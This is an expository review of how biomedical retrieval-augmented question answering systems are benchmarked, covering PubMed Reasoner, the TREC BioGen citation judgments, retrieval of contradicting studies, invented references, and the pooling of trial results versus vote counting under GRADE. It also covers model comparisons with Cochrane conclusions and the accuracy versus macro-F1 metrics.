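To know which step failed, developers have to score retrieval separately from answer writing. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) does this on 250 questions, with one score for the share of retrieved passages that are relevant and another for whether the passages contain everything the answer needs. GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and gave the scores, which the paper describes as a limitation.

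### How PubMed Reasoner searches

Zhang, Liu and Murai (2026), in *PubMed Reasoner*, put most of their effort into the query. Their system uses a general language model such as GPT-4o, with no extra training, and works as follows:

1. The model proposes MeSH terms, each with a reason, and selects the best. It joins separate concepts with AND and interchangeable ones with OR.
2. PubMed returns a ranked list. From the titles and abstracts alone, the model judges each term on coverage (whether the results contain the concept), alignment (whether they are relevant to the question) and redundancy (whether the term duplicates another).
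3. The model drops or replaces weak terms and writes a new query, and a rule-based program repairs any errors in its syntax. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the results stop improving or the budget runs out.
4. The model screens the top 20 papers by title and abstract. It reads those that remain in batches of five and extracts passages that directly address the question.
5. After each batch, it judges whether the passages cover the main parts of the question, and stops reading if they do.
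6. It condenses the passages into a summary of evidence, a paragraph that keeps the PMID beside each finding, and writes the answer from that summary.

On PubMedQA, about two thirds of the questions needed only the first batch, and over 80% needed no more than ten papers. Stopping early saves a lot of reading, but it is risky when studies disagree. If the first five papers on statins all resembled the one by Sakamoto and colleagues, the passages would cover the question well, so the system would stop without opening Zheng and colleagues' trial.

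Zhang and colleagues compared the system with a model that answers directly, a model that searches once, and a self-reflection agent that drafts an answer, looks for gaps in its evidence, and searches again. The cost figures are for PubMedQA with a GPT model.

| Method | Accuracy with Gemini 2.5 | Accuracy with GPT-4o | Input tokens, compared with a direct answer | Model calls | PubMed searches |
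|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 75.64 | 75.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One search | 72.30 | 73.28 | 1.64 times | 2 | 1 |
| Self-reflection | 77.08 | 77.12 | 225 times | 13.08 | 3.52 |
| PubMed Reasoner | 77.26 | 78.32 | 97 times | 7.61 | 2.49 |

A single search made the answers worse, probably because an unrefined query returns only loosely related papers. PubMed Reasoner scored 1.6 points higher than a direct answer with Gemini and 3.1 points higher with GPT-4o. It read about 53,000 tokens per question, though that was less than half as many as the self-reflection agent read.

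Its best score, 78.32%, is 0.32 points above the human reference score, a difference of fewer than two of the 500 test questions. The 95% interval around the score is about 3.6 points either way, so the system and the human annotator are level. On clinical knowledge questions from a general exam benchmark, GPT-4o's score rose from 60.64% to 63.21%. The smallest models did not improve. On PubMedQA, the score of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 68.08% to 67.24%, while that of the version with 72 billion rose from 74.89% to 76.42%.

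PubMedQA is also a strange test for a search system, because each question comes from a paper whose conclusion gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues limited the search to the dataset's publication years, but they don't describe excluding that paper. They also score the queries by how well the terms match the MeSH headings that come with each question, which are those of the source paper. A system that does well on this measure is good at finding that one paper, but a doctor needs all the relevant ones.

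With Gemini, refining the query raised the share of final answers that cited at least one passage that had passed the system's checks from 64.46% to 82.64%, and raised accuracy from 75.60% to 77.26%. Even with refinement, about one answer in six cited no checked passage. The prompt allows this because it instructs the model to add its own knowledge when the sources are insufficient.

Most of the failures that Zhang and colleagues analysed came from the search. PubMed returned nothing in 54.1% of the failures, often because refinement had made the query too specific. For a question about whether the effects of mood stabilisers highlight the role of a gene regulator called REST, the refined query joined nine terms with AND, including the gene GAD1, which was not in the question, and no paper matched. Another 29.3% of the failures came from queries that left out a key concept, such as "Blood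 Viscosity" for a question about blood viscosity. The remaining 16.6% were timeouts and other technical errors. Oddly, no category covers a model that finds the right paper and misreads it, which surely happens sometimes.

### What the citations add to PubMed Reasoner's answers

Retrieving studies can correct a model's answer. When asked whether reducing screen time improves body mass index (BMI) in obese children, GPT-4o alone answered "yes", arguing that less sitting encourages activity. PubMed Reasoner answered "no" and cited a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials with 1,894 participants, in which the programmes reduced screen time but not BMI. GPT-4o's explanation is plausible, so a reader would need the trial results to see that its answer is wrong.

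In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the citations are less useful. Asked whether giving children sugary drinks early raises their risk of obesity, PubMed Reasoner answers "yes" and cites two studies. In one, a cohort study, babies who had juice before six months drank more juice at 24 months. In the other, a trial, teaching parents led them to introduce sugary drinks later. As the answer describes them, neither study measured obesity. The "yes" depends on a link between sugary drinks and obesity, which the answer calls "well-established" without citing a source, so counting references would overstate how well the answer is sourced.

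Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They had a GPT model compare PubMed Reasoner's explanations with those of Gemini without retrieval, using only questions that both had answered correctly. It chose PubMed Reasoner's evidence in 55.4% of cases and Gemini's in 40.8%. But the prompt included only the question and the two answers, so the GPT model could see that an answer had references but could not check them. The result is better evidence that the explanations are plausible than that the cited papers support them.

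### How TREC BioGen judges a citation

Human experts checked the papers that systems cited in BioGen, a track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), the yearly evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. *Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition. Systems received 65 health questions, 40 of them based on requests that the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. They had to answer from a collection of 20.7 million PubMed abstracts, citing up to three PubMed IDs (PMIDs) per sentence and at most 30 papers per answer.

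Assessors compared every cited abstract with the sentence it was attached to and gave the pair one of four labels:

- Supports: at least one sentence in the abstract agrees with the statement, and no other sentence in it contradicts the statement.
- Contradicts: at least one sentence disagrees with the statement or gives its opposite.
- Neutral: the abstract is on the topic but has nothing that would confirm or refute the statement.
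- Not relevant: the abstract has nothing to do with the statement.

These labels give two scores. Citation coverage is the share of an answer's sentences that have at least one supporting citation. The citation support rate is the share of all citations that are supporting. If an answer has four sentences and six citations, and its four supporting citations all belong to the same two sentences, its coverage is 50% and its support rate is 67%. A system can raise its coverage by citing three papers for every sentence, but its support rate will fall if many of them are neutral.

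Five teams submitted 30 runs (a run is one system's complete set of answers). In most runs, assessors judged that more than 90% of the answers at least partly answered the question. The citations did less well, with a best support rate (the share of citations that back their sentence) of 79.97%. The best coverage was 92.21%, from a run that used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters to find a source for each sentence, and its support rate was 73.62%. No more than 6% of the citations in any run contradicted their sentence, so most of the citations that failed were inconclusive papers on the right subject or papers on another subject.

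Two runs had an acceptable answer to all 65 questions and no citations at all. Good answers evidently don't require good references, or any.

### Two judges of the same citations

The 2025 edition drew 15 teams and 87 runs, according to Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. One of its two tasks again asked for cited answers, this time to 30 questions, in no more than 250 words and from 26.8 million abstracts. Experts fully assessed 17 of the runs. A language model, Llama 3.3, also judged whether each citation supported its sentence, so the two sets of scores can be compared:

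| Run | Coverage, experts | Coverage, Llama | Support rate, experts | Support rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 8B | 73.8 | 74.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| University of Amsterdam, Llama 70B | 87.6 | 98.8 | 79.0 | 98.2 |
| Team "dal", DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 96.7 |
| Team "hltcoe-rerank", GPT-5 | 74.7 | 97.0 | 70.0 | 94.5 |
| GE HealthCare | 50.1 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 94.4 |
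| Organisers' baseline | 38.4 | 55.8 | 45.0 | 77.8 |
| University of Udine, keyword search | 32.9 | 75.6 | 29.4 | 77.2 |

Gupta and colleagues write that the automatic scores were in line with the experts', which is roughly true of the order of the runs but not of the levels. Llama scored all 17 runs higher than the experts did on both measures. It judged that 94.4% of the citations in GE HealthCare's run and 96.7% in the DeepSeek run supported their statements, while the experts put these at 51.7% and 85.5%. Gupta and colleagues plan a proper analysis of the correlation. Until then, a support rate above 90% from an automatic judge is weak evidence that a doctor who opened the papers would agree.

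The experts' scores also suggest that the size of the writing model matters less than the rest of the system. The Udine and Amsterdam teams both used 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, but their support rates ranged from 22.6% to 92.4%. The Udine team kept the same writing model and varied the search, and its support rate was 22.6% with dense retrieval, 29.4% with keyword search, and 35.9% with keyword search and a reranker. Better retrieval helped, but most of the gap to Amsterdam must come from something else, perhaps the instructions or the way the model attached its citations. The run with GPT-5, the strongest writing model in the table, scored in the middle.

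### Finding the studies that contradict a statement

In the other task of the 2025 edition, systems received 194 sentences from expert-approved answers to 2024 questions, along with papers already known to support them. For each sentence, they had to find up to three more supporting papers and up to three contradicting ones, and list the contradicting ones first. If "statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation" were one of the sentences, Sakamoto and colleagues' paper would be among the known supporting papers, and a good system would return Zheng and colleagues' trial as contradicting evidence.

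Systems did badly at finding papers that contradict a statement. In an evaluation that used Llama as the judge, the best F1 score among 23 runs was 67.7 for supporting papers but 15.7 for contradicting ones, and three runs scored zero on contradictions. Experts assessed eight runs on ten of the questions. The organisers' simple baseline found the most contradictions, with a precision of 8.3%, and three of the eight runs found none that the experts accepted.

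The scores somewhat exaggerate the failure. Some of the sentences are so uncontroversial that probably no study contradicts them, such as the one defining cannabidiol as a non-psychoactive chemical found in cannabis. A perfect system would return nothing for such a sentence and might get no credit. The experts also judged only 244 abstracts, so returning a contradicting paper from outside that pool would count as a mistake.

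### Why similarity search returns agreement

In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) at GE HealthCare set out to diagnose another, more basic reason. The company's team entered both tasks.

Dense retrieval relies on a model that has learned to give similar vectors to texts about similar things. "Statins reduce atrial fibrillation after surgery" and "Statins do not reduce atrial fibrillation after surgery" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their vectors are almost identical, and searching with either sentence returns much the same list. Papers that agree with a claim are usually more common than papers that refute it, and they tend to share its wording, so they fill the top results. Sahoo and colleagues call this semantic collapse. The classifiers that check the results have a related weakness. Earlier work found that models like BERT often classify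 two texts as agreeing when they share many words.

BioGen had no labelled examples to develop on, so Sahoo and colleagues tested five designs on SciFact. They used a subset of 188 claims, 124 with a supporting abstract and 64 with a contradicting one, and searched 5,183 abstracts. They compared the designs by mean reciprocal rank, the average over claims of a score that is 1 if the first correct abstract is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

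| Design | Supporting | Contradicting | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, then a classifier | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.649 |
| Keyword and dense search combined | 0.859 | 0.385 | 0.698 |
| Dense search with 25 negated queries | 0.988 | 0.023 | 0.660 |
| Dense search with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 | 0.779 |
| Keyword search with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.790 |

The system rewrote each claim as 25 negated queries, using phrases such as "no effect of" and "fails to show", and searched with all of them. It still ranked supporting papers almost perfectly and barely ranked contradicting ones. Adding "no effect of" to a query barely changes its vector.

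The scoring formula made things worse. For each paper, a classifier judged whether the paper contradicts the claim and then, in reverse, whether the claim contradicts the paper, and the system averaged the two. Sahoo and colleagues give the example of the claim that a protein called ALDH1 goes with better outcomes in breast cancer. A study of 577 tumours linked it to poor prognosis. Read from paper to claim, the classifier was 99% sure of a contradiction. Read from claim to paper, it was 100% sure of agreement, which is simply wrong. Both averages came out at 0.50, and the formula then subtracted half the score for agreement and added a small bonus for negation words:

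> score = 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.267

With the first reading alone, the score would have been about 1.

Sahoo and colleagues use a simpler design. Their system retrieves 1,000 abstracts by keyword, splits them into sentences, and keeps only sentences with one of 23 negation phrases, such as "no evidence of". A classifier labels each remaining sentence, and the system returns the first three papers with a contradiction. When the classifier read whole abstracts instead of single sentences, its score for contradictions was 0.156 rather than 0.750, because one contradicting sentence gets lost among the others.

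In Sahoo and colleagues' results on contradictions, the filter accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Keyword search scored 0.109 without the filter and 0.750 with it. Dense search with the filter scored 0.766, so the choice of search engine made very little difference. These scores give little support to their conclusion that keyword search is the better basis. Their other argument for keyword search, that a dense index of all of PubMed would need far more memory and computing power, seems stronger.

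A filter for negation words also misses contradictions that contain none, such as "poor prognosis" against "better outcomes". In the statin case, a sentence reporting atrial fibrillation rates of 21.1% with the drug and 20.5% with placebo refutes the claim but would not pass the filter. The system would have to find another sentence in the abstract that states the result as a negative. For this reason, Sahoo and colleagues want to replace the fixed phrases with learned ones.

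Their run came fifth of 23 on contradictions in the competition, with an F1 score of 8.57. This is far below the SciFact results, even allowing for the different measure. PubMed is about 5,000 times larger than the SciFact collection, and every SciFact claim in the contradiction test had a contradicting abstract.

They did not have time to add the search for contradictions to the system that wrote answers, so GPT-4o saw only papers that the ordinary search ranked highly. The wording of a question can then determine which side the answer takes. When asked "Why are genetically modified foods bad?", their earliest version began by stating that there are several reasons and cited a paper for this claim. The final version began with a neutral description of the foods.

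### Whether the source exists

*When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. It argues that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably.

Invented references are a serious problem for models that cite from memory. *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence summaries* (2025) tested a hospital chat tool based on GPT-4 on questions that medical librarians had already answered for clinicians. The prompt did not ask for references, but many answers had them. The researchers picked 66 answers and could confirm that 60 of their 162 references (37%) existed. The librarians had also used 19 of those 60. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations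 Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) asked chat models for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, also without retrieval, and the rate of invented references varied by topic. One expert chose the topics, and nobody can repeat the audit exactly because the same prompt would produce different references on another day.

Retrieval mostly prevents invented citations, because the model can copy identifiers from its prompt. *VerifAI* (2026) describes an open-source system that gives a language model ten PubMed abstracts with their PMIDs and has it cite them in the text. Its developers trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to imitate GPT-4 Turbo's cited answers, none of which contained an invented PMID. They also checked 823 questions for which they knew the most relevant abstract, and GPT-4 Turbo had cited it in all but one.

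### Whether the source supports the statement

A cited paper can exist without supporting the statement it is cited for. SourceCheckup, the best-known audit of this kind, checks existence and support separately. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from medical web pages, such as those of the Mayo Clinic, and from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They put 800 questions to seven language models and asked for sources. The program then split each response into single statements, downloaded the sources, and had a language model decide whether any of them supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 statement-source pairs.

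Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained at least one statement that none of the sources supported. GPT-4o with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements still lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). In fact, about half of the responses were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in some responses. Finding one sound citation therefore tells a reader a little about the others in the same response.

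An automatic judge decided these cases too, and the BioGen results are a reason for caution about such judges. This one did better when checked: in an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. That version also found that GPT-4 with search never invented a web address, but nearly half of its responses contained at least one statement that its sources did not support.

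The models in SourceCheckup are several generations old, so the BioGen experts' 2025 scores are a better guide to more recent systems. Support rates in BioGen ranged from 23% to 92%, with most of the 17 runs between 50% and 85%. The two audits are not directly comparable, because SourceCheckup counts unsupported statements, while BioGen counts citations that don't support their statements. Both suggest that readers should expect at least one weak reference in an ordinary answer of several sentences.

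A source can fully support a statement and still be unreliable. In medicine, for example, an answer may accurately cite a small, badly designed study. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), an audit of general fact-checking, separately measured how often chat assistants relied on credible sites and how often the cited pages supported their statements. It presented each claim both as a fact-checker would word it and as someone who believes it would, because people looking for confirmation may get different sources.

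Developers can run a similar audit on each answer before anyone sees it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* splits a draft answer into single facts, checks each against the retrieved documents, and corrects those that fail. The reader can then trace each fact to its source. The method improved small models the most. For larger models, asking the model to revise its own answer worked about as well, though it did better with GPT models and worse with Gemini. The check uses only the documents the search found, so "Statins reduce atrial fibrillation after bypass surgery" would pass against Sakamoto and colleagues' abstract, no matter how many trials the search had missed.

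## Giving one answer when studies disagree or are weak

A search on the statin question can return both Sakamoto and colleagues' hospital study, which found less atrial fibrillation after surgery in patients given statins, and Zheng and colleagues' much larger trial, which found no difference. A system that answers only yes or no has to combine these results, and its answer can depend on how it combines them.

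In their 2021 paper, Kell and colleagues give a harder example, the question "Should spinal manipulations be used to treat headaches?" In spinal manipulation, a practitioner, often a chiropractor, applies force to the joints of the spine. Kell and colleagues found three reviews, all from 2011. A guideline for chiropractors concluded that treatment including manipulation improves migraine and cervicogenic headache, which originates in the neck. A systematic review on migraine reached no firm conclusion and called for better trials. A second, on cervicogenic headache, found mixed results, and the only trial that accounted for placebo effects did not show a benefit.

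One review is favourable and two are inconclusive. Sharma and colleagues' rule for BioASQ would give "yes", because one source supports the statement and none contradicts it. Science Checker's majority vote would more likely give "neutral". Neither answer would show a doctor that the reviews cover different types of headache, and the one-to-two tally doesn't match the evidence for any single type. Migraine and cervicogenic headache each have one favourable source and one inconclusive one. For tension-type headache, even the guideline describes the evidence for manipulation alone as equivocal.

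Kell and colleagues want a system to tell the doctor about such a conflict and put the most rigorous review first. A justification along those lines might be:

> The answer is uncertain. A 2011 guideline for chiropractors supports spinal manipulation for migraine and for headaches that start in the neck, but systematic reviews from the same year found the evidence for both inconclusive. For neck-related headaches, the one trial that accounted for placebo effects did not show a benefit.

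### Counting votes and pooling results

Counting can mislead even when every study agrees. Suppose five trials compare a drug plus usual care with usual care alone, and each finds a risk ratio for stroke of 0.80, meaning 20% fewer strokes with the drug. Researchers analyse such ratios on a logarithmic scale, where ln 0.80 = −0.223. In each trial the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance, is 0.15. The test statistic for each trial is

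> *z* = −0.223 / 0.15 = −1.49

By convention, a result is statistically significant if *z* is below −1.96 or above 1.96. None of the five trials meets this threshold, and each has a 95% interval of 0.60 to 1.07, which includes 1. All five abstracts therefore report no significant effect, and a system that counts them as votes answers "no" by five to zero.

A meta-analysis pools the results instead. It gives each trial a weight, *w* = 1/SE², so that more precise trials count for more, and averages the log risk ratios *y*:

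> pooled estimate = Σ*wy* / Σ*w*, with standard error 1/√Σ*w*

Here the five estimates are equal, so the average is still −0.223. The standard error shrinks to 0.15/√5 = 0.067, which makes *z* about −3.33 and the 95% interval 0.70 to 0.91, so the same five trials now support "yes".

The vote fails because a non-significant result in a small trial doesn't show that the drug does nothing. If the drug cuts strokes by 20%, a trial of this precision has about a 32% chance of a significant result. The chance that most of the trials are significant is about 19% with five trials and about 3% with 25, so adding trials makes the vote more likely to be wrong. The Cochrane Handbook, the manual for Cochrane's reviewers, rules out counting votes by statistical significance. When pooling isn't possible, it accepts a count of how many studies point in each direction. All five trials favour the drug, which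 would happen one time in 32 if the drug had no effect and trials were equally likely to lean either way.

On the statin question, the two studies tie if each gets one vote, but weights calculated from the published figures would count the larger trial roughly 25 times as heavily as the hospital study.

Pooling can understate the uncertainty when trials differ. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce a Cochrane analysis of two trials of a cholera vaccine. After two years, the risk ratio was 0.24 in one trial and 0.55 in the other, and the two intervals don't overlap. The formula above would give 0.32, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38 that contains neither trial's result. The reviewers used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial and adds that variation to each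 trial's uncertainty. They got 0.36, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. The answer to "Does the vaccine prevent cholera?" is "yes" either way, but under the random-effects model the protection could be anywhere from 19% to 84%.

Pooling also goes wrong when a system counts several papers about one trial as separate trials. If the five papers in the stroke example all reported the same trial, the correct interval would still be 0.60 to 1.07, and the narrower one would be falsely precise. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give too much weight to papers from the same trial, even though they can recognise that the papers are related. The three headache reviews could have a similar problem, since reviews of the same treatment from the same year may well share trials.

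### A public search tool that counts papers

For suitable questions, Consensus, a search engine for research papers, sorts the papers it finds into "yes", "possibly", "mixed" and "no" and displays the percentages in its Consensus Meter. Clarkson University's student guide *Consensus Tips 1* (2026) describes the meter as the response to yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves memory.

Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, asked the search tool Consensus whether chess training improves children's academic performance (Tay, 2025, *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries*). Its meter, which sorts studies by their answer, put seven under "yes", two under "possibly", four under "mixed" and four under "no". None of the seven "yes" studies was a randomised trial, systematic review or meta-analysis. The studies with those stronger designs were among the more negative,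 so Tay concluded that the evidence points to no causal effect, although "yes" had the most studies.

Tay could work this out because the tool also shows how many studies in each group have strong designs, along with the papers' average age, journal rank and citation count. That is much better than a bare tally, but users have to weigh the evidence themselves. Tay (2025), in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*, considers the meter fine for a quick check but calls it essentially vote counting. The percentages also depend on which papers are included, since the tool summarises at most 10, 20 or 50, depending on the search mode.

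### What GRADE adds to a "yes" or "no"

Pooling reduces random error but not bias. If all five stroke trials had the same flaw, the pooled result would be precise but possibly wrong. Reviewers therefore also rate their confidence in the evidence, usually with a framework called GRADE.

GRADE rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, such as Sakamoto and colleagues', starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, disagree with each other, give imprecise results, or involve different patients or outcomes from those in the question. They also lower it if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large. Each rating applies to all the evidence on one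 outcome, so a drug can have high-certainty evidence on strokes and low-certainty evidence on side effects.

Review authors choose their verbs to match. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, a test of language models, uses wording rules that would turn a verdict on the stroke drug into the following sentences:

| Certainty | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces strokes. | The drug makes little or no difference to strokes. |
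| Moderate | The drug probably reduces strokes. | The drug probably makes little or no difference. |
| Low | The drug may reduce strokes. | The drug may make little or no difference. |
| Very low | It is very uncertain whether the drug reduces strokes. | It is very uncertain whether the drug reduces strokes. |

A "yes" can therefore stand for three quite different statements, and at the lowest level "yes" and "no" become the same sentence. To be useful, a justification has to disclose the grade and the reason for it, as well as the size of the effect and the number and type of studies. For the stroke drug, it might be:

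> Probably yes. Five randomised trials together show about 20% fewer strokes with the drug (risk ratio 0.80, 95% interval 0.70 to 0.91), although no single trial was large enough to show this. The certainty is moderate because patients knew which treatment they were getting.

### Comparing models with systematic reviews

Polzak and colleagues built MedEvidence to test whether language models reach the same conclusions as Cochrane's reviewers when given the same studies. Annotators turned findings from 100 reviews into 284 questions about how an outcome differs between two treatments. The permitted answers were "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The prompt included the relevant studies, in full where the licence allowed and otherwise as abstracts, so the 24 models didn't have to search for them.

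The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. Medical fine-tuning didn't improve accuracy and usually lowered it. *MedMeta* (2026), which has models write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the abstracts of its studies, similarly finds that retrieval matters more than medical fine-tuning.

Models did worst on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect". They rarely chose it and often confused it with "no difference". One question compared daily COVID-19 testing of school contacts with ten days of isolation. The only study found an infection rate ratio of 0.96, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.22. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff had no test results and the interval was wide. All 24 models answered the question incorrectly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" and considered only symptomatic infections,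 although the question covered all infections.

Telling the models to assess study quality didn't solve this. Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for each study's design, population and level of evidence before the answer. The prompt helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

Some of the mismatch comes from the test itself. The annotators recorded "no significant difference" as "no difference", the same mistake that makes vote counts unreliable. They also recorded "may reduce" as "lower", so the reference answers omit the reviewers' caution. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92.5% of questions when every source agreed with the reviewers, but on only 41.2% when none did. Part of that gap comes from the method, because Polzak and colleagues determined which sources agreed by having DeepSeek V3 itself answer from each one alone.

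Later tests also require the system to search. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews and tested eight systems on 268 recent ones. They split each answer into single facts and scored its precision (the share of its facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions) and recall (the share of the review's conclusions that it covers). When the systems could find the review online, the best one, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had an F1 of 0.508. Its score fell to 0.337 when Jung and colleagues blocked Cochrane pages and anything newer than the review. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 under the same restriction.

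A true fact that the review doesn't mention also lowers precision, so these scores are not error rates. Two doctors who labelled a sample for precision agreed on only 69% of the facts. The contradictions are more worrying. Jung and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, without blocking the reviews, and 50.8% of its answers contradicted the review on at least one fact. In 18 of 20 logs from the systems they tested, they found errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of results that reviewers had called very uncertain.

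Gumus measured that kind of overstatement with 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four models with public weights searched the literature three times for each question. Language models graded the answers, and doctors have not yet checked the grading. The models nearly always got the direction of the effect right and gave a certainty level within one step of the reviewers'. Their most common fault was wording that didn't match the certainty, which occurred in 19% to 33% of answers depending on the model. Most of those answers were too strong. A typical one called the certainty low and then stated flatly that the treatment "makes little or no difference". The fault appeared in 48% of answers on low-certainty evidence and 10% of answers on high-certainty evidence.

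Even after finding and reading the review, models overstated its conclusion in 18% of their answers. When Gumus hid the reviews, the errors tended to be understatements instead. An AI assistant examined 17 failed answers from that condition. Ten gave a lower certainty than the review and two overclaimed.

### When abstracts contradict each other

Models can also be too cautious. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. They grouped the questions by whether the findings are compatible, seem to conflict only because the study conditions differ, really conflict, or don't answer the question. For real conflicts, two reviewers confirmed which conclusion the abstracts support better, for example because it comes from a randomised trial.

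The models chose the reviewers' conclusion in only 4.1% to 33.9% of the real conflicts, even though they were told that the studies conflicted and that they should pick the better-supported side. In 69% of the failures, the answer didn't commit to a conclusion, while misread abstracts accounted for just 1.5%.

Some of these may not be failures. One question is how ANP, a hormone from the heart, affects the kidney enzyme renin. Some rat studies found that ANP stimulates renin and others found that it inhibits renin. The reference answer is inhibition. A system that reported both findings without choosing one would fail, although Kell and colleagues recommend a similar response when sources are equally reliable. Zhang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that other conclusions can have partial support.

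One habit could explain both this hedging and the seemingly opposite overconfidence that Polzak and colleagues found. A model that repeats what the abstracts report will give a confident answer when a single weak study is worded confidently, and an uncertain one when two studies disagree. Weighing the studies would correct both errors. In one of Polzak and colleagues' examples, two studies of drainage after surgery gave conflicting results on lymphocysts (pockets of fluid). DeepSeek V3 listed the findings and answered "uncertain effect", while the reviewers pooled the data and found no significant difference.

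### "Maybe", and when to give no answer

PubMedQA's "maybe" label gives models a little practice at expressing uncertainty, but only 11% of the hand-labelled questions have that answer. A system that never answers "maybe", like Hasan and colleagues' T5 models, can still reach up to 89% accuracy, well above the human reference score. People find these questions hard too. If the annotator who couldn't see the conclusions did equally well on "yes" and "no", the published accuracy and macro-F1 imply an F1 of only about 55 for "maybe". The label also describes conditional or mixed findings in a single paper, so a model that predicts it well may still not recognise when a whole literature is weak.

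Sometimes a system should answer neither yes nor no. Kell and colleagues give the example of whether speech therapy helps with dysarthria, a difficulty in speaking clearly, after a brain injury. If a search finds no relevant studies, the system should explain that the literature can't answer the question. Answering "no" would treat the lack of studies as evidence that the therapy doesn't work.

Models vary widely in how well they respond to questions that the supplied abstracts don't answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues included 481 such questions in their study. One was about how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but its abstracts covered only how prolactin affects sodium. Even when told in the prompt that the evidence was insufficient, MedGemma responded acceptably to only 53% of these questions and the general model it is based on to 56%. The other six models each responded acceptably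 to at least 95%.

In Synergy, BioASQ's task on developing topics, experts decide when there is enough evidence to answer a question. An expert asks a question without knowing whether the literature can answer it yet. Systems return documents and snippets, and the expert judges them. Systems submit exact and ideal answers only after the expert marks the question "ready to answer", and the expert assesses those answers too. The process runs for four rounds and takes in new publications as they appear.

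Nentidis and colleagues report that the 2026 edition started with 63 new questions, on topics such as cancer treatment and infectious diseases, and added three older ones in the second round. No questions were ready to be answered in the first round, but 42 of 66 were in the second and 47 of 48 were in the last. By the end, there was enough material to answer 61 of the 63 new questions. For 48 questions, at least one system wrote an ideal answer that the expert considered good enough to serve as a reference.

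The best macro-F1 on yes/no questions was 1.000 in the second round, 0.771 in the third and 0.890 in the fourth. With only 15 yes/no questions in the whole task, a few wrong answers could account for the drop in the third round. Systems are told which questions are ready to answer, so these scores don't show whether they could recognise on their own when to wait.

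## Scoring answers and justifications

BioASQ scores a system's exact answers and ideal answers separately, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other. In the first batch of BioASQ's *Task 12b*, the main question answering task of 2024, an entry called bioinfo-2 answered "yes" to all 25 yes/no questions, although the correct answer to 10 of them was "no". Experts still gave its ideal answers 4.76 out of 5 for containing the necessary information, the second-highest mark in the batch. The team probably filled in "yes" by default, because the entry left the other exact answers blank.

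### Accuracy and macro-F1

As on PubMedQA, accuracy flatters a system that always answers "yes" when most of the correct answers are "yes", while macro-F1 does not. The F1 score for "yes" is

> F1("yes") = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of "yes" questions that the system answered "yes", FP the number of "no" questions that it answered "yes", and FN the number of "yes" questions that it answered "no". The F1 score for "no" swaps the two answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two:

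> macro-F1 = (F1("yes") + F1("no")) / 2

The first batch of BioASQ's Task 7b, from 2019, had 29 yes/no questions, of which 23 had the answer "yes" and 6 had the answer "no". One entry answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 23/29, or 79.3%. Its F1 was 46/52 = 0.885 for "yes" and zero for "no", so its macro-F1 was 0.442. Another entry answered 21 of the "yes" questions and one of the "no" questions correctly. It had a lower accuracy, 75.9%, but a higher macro-F1, 0.540.

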